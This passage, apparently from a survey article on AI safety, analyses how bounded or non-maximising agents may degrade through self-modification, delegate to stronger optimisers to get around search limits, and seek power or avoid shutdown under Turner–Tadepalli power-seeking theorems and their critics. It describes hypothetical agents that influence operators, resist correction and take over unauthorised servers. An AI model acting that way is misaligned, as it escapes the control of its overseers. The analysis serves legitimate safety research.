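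With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the agent's maximum expected return is 10. The possible loss is 0.1 at step 1, 0.29 at step 11 and 2.4 at step 31, and it reaches the full 10 by step 45. An agent could behave this way if each policy replaces itself with a slightly different one. The first 44 policies take the good action and earn 1 each, and all later ones take the bad action and earn nothing. Discounted to step 1, the lost rewards are worth 10 × 0.9⁴⁴, or about 0.097, which is within the agent's margin of 0.1.

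Heavier discounting makes the decline faster. With γ = 0.99 and the same ε, the agent has to behave well for 688 steps before it can stop. If the discount factor matches how much the designer cares about the future, this decline hardly matters. It is a problem when the designer cares about the distant future but discounts it to make planning manageable, which Tětek and colleagues think is likely.

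A perfect optimiser doesn't deteriorate like this. Tom Everitt and colleagues showed in 2016 that if such an agent judges every change by its current utility function, its later policies are as good as its first. Setting ε to zero in the formula gives essentially the same result. The loss also doesn't grow if a perfect optimiser has slightly wrong information. If its utility function is off by at most ε at each step, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) from any point onwards, however often it has modified itself. With γ = 0.9 and an error of 0.01, it loses at most 0.2 out of a maximum of 10. But this agent preserves its utility function whether that function is good or bad.

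How self-modifying agents compare with fixed ones depends on how one defines a fixed agent. Tětek and colleagues assume that a fixed agent stays within ε of the best in every situation it could reach, so its loss never grows. But a fixed policy that counted steps could also act well 44 times and then badly forever, while still being within ε of the best at the start. Self-modification matters because a designer who has checked the original policy in every situation hasn't checked the policies that replace it.

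The theorem describes the worst case and doesn't predict that real agents will get worse. It assumes that the agent can adopt any policy it can name, that changing policy has no direct effect on the world, and that nobody can correct the agent. Tětek and colleagues suggest studying agents that know about their own errors, because this knowledge might make them more reluctant to change themselves. They also point out that an agent with only a weak ability to modify itself might achieve almost any change given enough time, for example by influencing its operators.

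### Starting a stronger optimiser

An agent can also start another program without changing its own code. Suppose it has to schedule repairs for a power network. It can work out a schedule itself, which takes 50 comparisons and succeeds 90% of the time. Or it can issue one command that starts an optimiser, which compares a billion schedules and succeeds 99% of the time. The agent looks one step ahead, compares the two success rates, and issues the command.

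Limiting the agent's own search gives it more reason to delegate. If each comparison it makes subtracts 0.01 from the value of the outcome, doing the work itself is worth 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40, while delegating is still worth 0.99. With a hard limit of 40 comparisons, the agent can't finish the schedule itself, so the command is the only way to complete the task. Armstrong's satisficer can reach a similar result by building a maximiser, but here the optimiser already exists, so the agent doesn't have to plan how to build one.

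Deducting points for the helper's comparisons at the same rate would bring the penalty for delegating to 10 million points, so the agent would do the work itself. Applying this penalty requires somebody to measure the computation of every program the agent can start, including those on other people's machines.

A quantilizer would rarely delegate to an optimiser if people rarely do, just as it would rarely build a maximiser. Suppose the agent's own schedules cause an accident once in a million times, and the optimiser's do so once in ten times because its score ignores accidents. If human operators use the optimiser for only one task in 100,000, the default risk of an accident is about two in a million, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 keeps the risk below two in 10,000. If operators use the optimiser for one task in ten, the default risk rises to about 1% and the quantilizer's upper bound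 rises to 100%.

### Bounding capabilities and access

Designers can limit an agent's abilities and what it can reach, as well as how much it searches. Mateusz's *Bounded AI might be viable*, from early 2025, describes one such proposal, developed at the research group Convergence Analysis. A bounded AI would be strong in the abilities its job needs and weak in those that would let it cause large effects nobody could stop. For example, a laboratory assistant that searches for new drugs would need to understand the scientific literature and design experiments, but it shouldn't be good at persuading people or know enough computer engineering to copy itself elsewhere.

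The proposal is to assess how large such a system's effects can be and whether people can interrupt them in time, both inside its area of work and outside it. The limits should be stricter outside that area, where operators usually have less control. Interruption works only if warning signs appear before the damage becomes unacceptable and somebody is watching for them. In the drug example, a trustworthy person or a non-AI system would check each experiment before the assistant runs it.

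These limits have to apply to the whole system, not just the model. Mateusz points out that a model may gain abilities when developers connect it to other software and lose some when they monitor it. In the repair example, an evaluator who tested only the scheduling agent would find that it can manage 50 comparisons. But the system also includes the optimiser that the agent can start, so the designer has to limit that optimiser or remove the command that starts it.

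Keeping useful and dangerous abilities apart may be difficult. One of Mateusz's examples is a programming agent that can write and test software but can't improve itself, copy itself elsewhere or deliberately insert security flaws. Much of the knowledge it needs to write and test software would also help it do these things. Mateusz calls an area high-risk when useful and dangerous abilities are hard to separate, and doesn't claim to know whether a system can be both useful enough and safe.

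As evidence that an AI can be strong in some abilities and weak in others, Mateusz cites AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and does little else, and the uneven skills of language models at the time. He acknowledges that this unevenness might not last. One commenter on the post doubted that developers yet know how to build an AI that reasons very well in a narrow area without reasoning well in general. The commenter also argued that even if the leading laboratories adopted such limits, others would soon build more powerful systems without them.

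Limits on access are easier to check than limits on ability. If an engineer disconnects the right-hand button from the dam, the two-button agent cannot flood the town, however much it searches. But the engineer has to know what the button controls. Mateusz accepts a similar restriction by excluding areas where mistakes could be very harmful and people understand too little to set the limits, including the automation of AI safety research as a whole.

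## Power-seeking by agents that do not maximise

Limits on an agent's access protect people only as long as the agent leaves those limits in place. An agent that gains money, computers or influence may be able to remove them, and an agent that nobody can switch off can keep trying. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that survival and resources help with so many goals that many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them, an idea known as instrumental convergence.

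In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli proved that satisficers, random choosers and even agents that minimise their utility tend, like maximisers, to favour the larger of two sets of outcomes. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* is more reassuring about some agents that do not maximise. It says that maximising utility quickly gives an agent an interest in controlling everything, at least for many utility functions, but it exempts agents whose utility is easy to satisfy and agents that care only about the near future.

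### Counting the ways to choose

The main example is a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man. If the agent goes left, a ghost kills it at once. If it goes right, it survives and can choose between a cherry and an apple. The agent can therefore bring about any of three outcomes with certainty, and it survives in two of them.

The agent's decision procedure has a parameter that somebody can change, here a list of utilities, one for each outcome. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways, which together are called the orbit of the parameter. The table gives the chance that each kind of agent survives.

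| Utility of ghost, cherry, apple | Maximiser | Boltzmann chooser | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 10, 0, 5 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 5, 10, 0 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 5, 0, 10 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 0, 10, 5 | 1 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 0, 5, 10 | 1 | 1.000 | 1 |

The maximiser survives in four permutations and dies in two. The Boltzmann chooser follows the softmax rule with β = 1 and equal default probabilities, and it almost always does what the maximiser does. The satisficer picks at random among the outcomes worth at least 3. It favours survival in two permutations, is indifferent in the other four and never favours death. (A caption in the paper gives two thirds as the share of permutations that strictly favour survival for every type of agent, but the paper's own figures for the satisficer show one third.)

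To state the general theorem, let A be the smaller set of outcomes and B the larger. Let f(A | θ) be the probability that the agent picks an outcome in A when its parameter is θ. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if some permutation turns every parameter that favours A into one that favours B. It is retargetable n times over if n permutations do this in each orbit and never produce the same parameter twice. Turner and Tadepalli prove that in every orbit of such a procedure,

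(number of θ with f(B | θ) > f(A | θ)) ≥ n × (number of θ with f(B | θ) < f(A | θ)).

The proof is a counting argument. Each parameter that favours A has n partners that favour B, and no two parameters share a partner. In the maximiser's case, one permutation swaps the utilities of the ghost and the cherry, and another swaps those of the ghost and the apple. With utilities listed in the order ghost, cherry, apple, the two permutations turn 10, 5, 0 into 5, 10, 0 and 0, 5, 10. They turn 10, 0, 5 into 0, 10, 5 and 5, 0, 10. The two assignments that favour death therefore have four different partners that favour survival, two for each, so n is 2.

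Ties count for neither side, so the satisficer meets the inequality with 2 ≥ 2 × 0. If survival led to 500 outcomes and death to one, at least 500 of every 501 permutations would favour survival or be tied.

The result covers every procedure whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of its options, provided that B contains n copies of A and the permutations leave the menu unchanged. It applies to an agent that draws several options uniformly at random and keeps the best, and to a quantilizer whose base distribution is uniform. It doesn't apply to an agent that always picks the ghost, because changing the utilities doesn't change that agent's choice.

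### Is a random choice power-seeking?

An agent that ignores its utilities and picks one of the three outcomes at random survives two thirds of the time. It too meets the definition, though trivially, because no parameter makes it favour death.

Over the six permutations, the maximiser, the Boltzmann chooser and the satisficer in the table all have the same average survival rate, two thirds. They distinguish the outcomes only by their utilities, and each outcome has each utility equally often, so each outcome has an average probability of one third. Optimising harder changes which permutations lead to death, but not the average survival rate. The tendency to survive therefore doesn't come from strong optimisation, and weakening the optimisation can't remove it.

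It may seem odd to call this power-seeking. Turner and Tadepalli use the term for where a policy leads, whatever its motive. A policy seeks power if it moves to states from which an optimal agent could do well under a wide range of reward functions. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out the measure of power that Turner and others had introduced in 2021:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

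Here V*(s) is the highest discounted reward the agent can collect from state s, R(s) is the reward in s itself, γ is the discount factor, and the average runs over possible reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave then has a power of 1/2. If the agent can move to whichever of k such states has the highest reward, its power is k/(k + 1), or 0.9 for nine states. By this measure, an agent that chooses at random can seek power without having any goals.

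But even the random chooser has to be competent, because it picks an outcome at random and then does whatever is necessary to reach it. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination. Pressing buttons at random is more like turning the steering wheel at random, and an agent that played Pac-Man that way would probably die early in the game.

### Permutations are not probabilities

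The theorem counts parameters, but most permutations of a system's utilities may have no realistic chance of occurring. Thorstad gives the example of choosing between helping an old lady cross the street, valued at 1, and robbing her, valued at −100. Swapping the two values makes robbery the preferred option. If blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 are added, 18 of the 24 permutations favour a crime, but a decent person doesn't become more likely to commit one because there are more crimes to choose from. Thorstad argues that an AI with a reasonable ability to learn values, trained in reasonably chosen environments, would be in a similar position.

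An earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), makes a related objection, that the theorems' assumptions take almost no account of designers. The theorems describe what might happen if nobody used any judgement, whereas we want to know what will happen given the choices designers will really make.

Turner defended the counting on the grounds that designers may not know which utilities they have produced, and that if there are more ways to get an objective wrong, it is more likely that somebody has done so. The count is then informative about what failures look like, but not about how often they occur. Suppose training produces the intended utilities 99% of the time and otherwise a random permutation of them. If the larger set has 500 times as many outcomes, nearly all the failures favour it, but the overall chance that the agent favours it is still about 1%.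 If training succeeded half the time, that chance would be about 50%.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses a later result for trained agents that assumes less about which goals are possible. The result considers only goals consistent with the rewards the agent received in training, which excludes many permutations. But it replaces one idealisation with another, because it still assumes that the agent learns such a goal.

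Thorstad also doubts that failures would be extreme. When GPT-4o was told to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up its research. This is some evidence that language models understand the objections to such a plan, but much weaker evidence about how a model would act if it had the means to carry it out.

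### Keeping options open is not disempowering people

Even an agent that values power may not do everything it can to get it. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of a person's goals, but most people wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. An argument that supports predictions of catastrophe has to show that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The theorems show only that most permutations favour keeping options open. In 2021, Turner and others conjectured that far-sighted optimal agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they didn't prove it.

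Thorstad illustrates how much the theorem's implications depend on the way a model divides up outcomes. Models of this kind usually represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can't leave. Suppose a designer replaces it with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent can move freely but do only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most permutations favour entering it. In the Pac-Man example, distinguishing five ways for the ghost to kill the player would make five of the seven outcomes deaths, and a maximiser would then choose death in about 71% of permutations.

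Designers have an easy way to make real agents safe if those agents would enter Dreamland. But if agents would see that its states are all much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to what they will do. A defender of the theorems could reply that we should count only differences an agent might care about, and that the outside world contains more of these than a simulated bedroom does. That seems plausible, but it requires a theory of which goals agents are likely to have, and the theorems were meant to work without one.

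In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow starts from random desires and finds a narrower set of tendencies. The agent assigns a value to each way the world could be, and the values are drawn independently from symmetrical distributions with the same average. In a one-off choice, the agent is then as likely to prefer one option as any other. For example, suppose Pac-Man could still avoid the ghost but would then get one of the two fruits at random. If utilities of 10, 5 and 0 were assigned to death and the two fruits, a maximiser would favour death in two of the six permutations, favour survival in two, and be indifferent in two. The bias towards survival in the original game comes entirely from the later choice between fruits.

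Gallow finds a bias towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose an agent sees a different prize each day for ten days and can take only one. If its desires are random, it has a 90% chance of passing up the first prize, because one of the other nine is probably better. But this bias doesn't always favour survival. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent can stop safely or play a round of Russian roulette, and faces the same choice again each time it survives. If there are at most nine rounds, the agent has ten plans, from stopping immediately to playing every round, and nine of them involve playing the first round. If it is equally likely to follow any of the ten, it plays the first round 90% of the time and dies about half the time.

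Gallow finds two further biases, towards leaving less to chance and towards keeping one's present desires, but no general bias towards gaining resources or technology. He also stresses that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely". Someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to say either. Removing humanity might even leave an agent with fewer choices to make later, since dealing with other agents forces many decisions.

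Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's version of the argument first needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, or help with it.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends part of the original idea against these criticisms. It argues that instrumental convergence contains some important truth, and that results of this kind are more likely to predict behaviour if agents have the opportunity to gain absolute or near-absolute power. This restriction is reasonable because the risk of prison and the small gain may partly deter someone from robbing a bank, but neither would restrain an agent that could take control of everything with little risk. The agent's other values might still restrain it. The paper doesn't defend the whole argument that power-seeking makes advanced AI catastrophically dangerous.

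### Can training reach the larger set?

For a trained system, the parameter is usually the reward function, and the procedure is the whole training process. Retargetability then means that changing the rewards changes what the trained agent does. Turner and Tadepalli examine this in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects items. The player can end on far more screens by leaving the first room than by staying in it. An agent that could reach any of these screens and maximised a reward based on the final screen would therefore leave the room under most permutations of the rewards.

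Real training methods may not reach those screens. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to train an agent that leaves the first room, whatever rewards are assigned to items, so it isn't retargetable in the required sense. A better algorithm might explore three more rooms and find a sword. If its agent stayed in the first room because keys were worth more, swapping the rewards for keys and swords would make it leave to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and that they would eventually train agents that seek power in the real world.

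Rewards may also fail to become the agent's goals. Turner has argued that reward modifies a network during training but doesn't necessarily make it aim for more reward. A network trained with a permuted reward function might therefore learn different habits without pursuing the permuted rewards. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge this and list agents that are aligned or not retargetable among the cases where their results give no cause for concern.

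Turner's view of the theorems has changed. In a doctoral thesis, Turner (2022) concluded that because most goals conflict with ours, an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction". Turner later accepted a critic's objection that it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all, and called the earlier refusal to listen a serious error. Turner still thinks the theorems reveal something about agents that plan with an internal utility function. By September 2024, Turner was less pessimistic about technical alignment and attributed most of the remaining risk to misuse.

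Whether current systems avoid shutdown for reasons like those the theorems describe is an empirical question. According to *The Veto Variable*, power-seeking has been proved or measured only in limited settings, such as optimal policies with symmetrical reward distributions and learning agents in small grid worlds. The paper leaves open whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as undesirable.

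### Which bounds make a difference

These objections apply differently to bounded agents. Thorstad's example of the old lady works because a decent person doesn't consider how many crimes are possible. But the satisficer in the theorem picks at random from all the options that meet its threshold, so the number of options of each kind determines how likely it is to choose that kind.

Suppose 1,000 plans would complete a modest task, and 990 of them begin by taking over a server the agent has no permission to use. A satisficer that picks uniformly among the 1,000 takes over the server 99% of the time. It does this even though it gains nothing from the extra computing power, and its utility function need not be unusual. The risk here comes from the share of qualifying plans that begin with the takeover, so lowering the target wouldn't help if most of the additional plans that qualified began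 the same way.

Simon's satisficer accepts the first good-enough option it finds, so the theorem doesn't cover it unless the order of search is suitably random. In the Pac-Man example, an agent with a threshold of 3 that always considered the ghost first would die in four of the six permutations. Death is a bad outcome in the game, but always considering shutdown first could make an AI accept it whenever it was good enough. Such an agent treats options differently because of what they are, which a rule based only on expected utility can't do.

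A base distribution that reflects human behaviour has a similar effect. Suppose human operators take over a server in one job out of 10,000, and half of the plans they choose complete the task. A satisficer that samples from their behaviour takes over a server at most once in 5,000 jobs. By the quantilizer cost bound, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 and the same base distribution does so at most 1% of the time. Both limits hold under every permutation of the utilities, even if there are a million ways to take over a server and only one way to leave it alone.

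Short-sighted agents may lack the tendency to survive for a different reason. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five possible first moves. Turner and Tadepalli imagine that the player will die unless it climbs down a ladder, which is one of the five. If the five rewards are all different, an agent that maximises only the immediate reward for its first move climbs down in one fifth of the permutations of those rewards, and dies in the rest. An agent that maximises the reward for where it ends up usually survives. But an accurate value estimate would restore the short-sighted agent's tendency to survive.

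A limit on competence can protect against power-seeking too, as it does for DQN, but the protection disappears when the agent learns to reach more outcomes. The limit also makes the agent less useful, because developers want systems they can direct to many different tasks.
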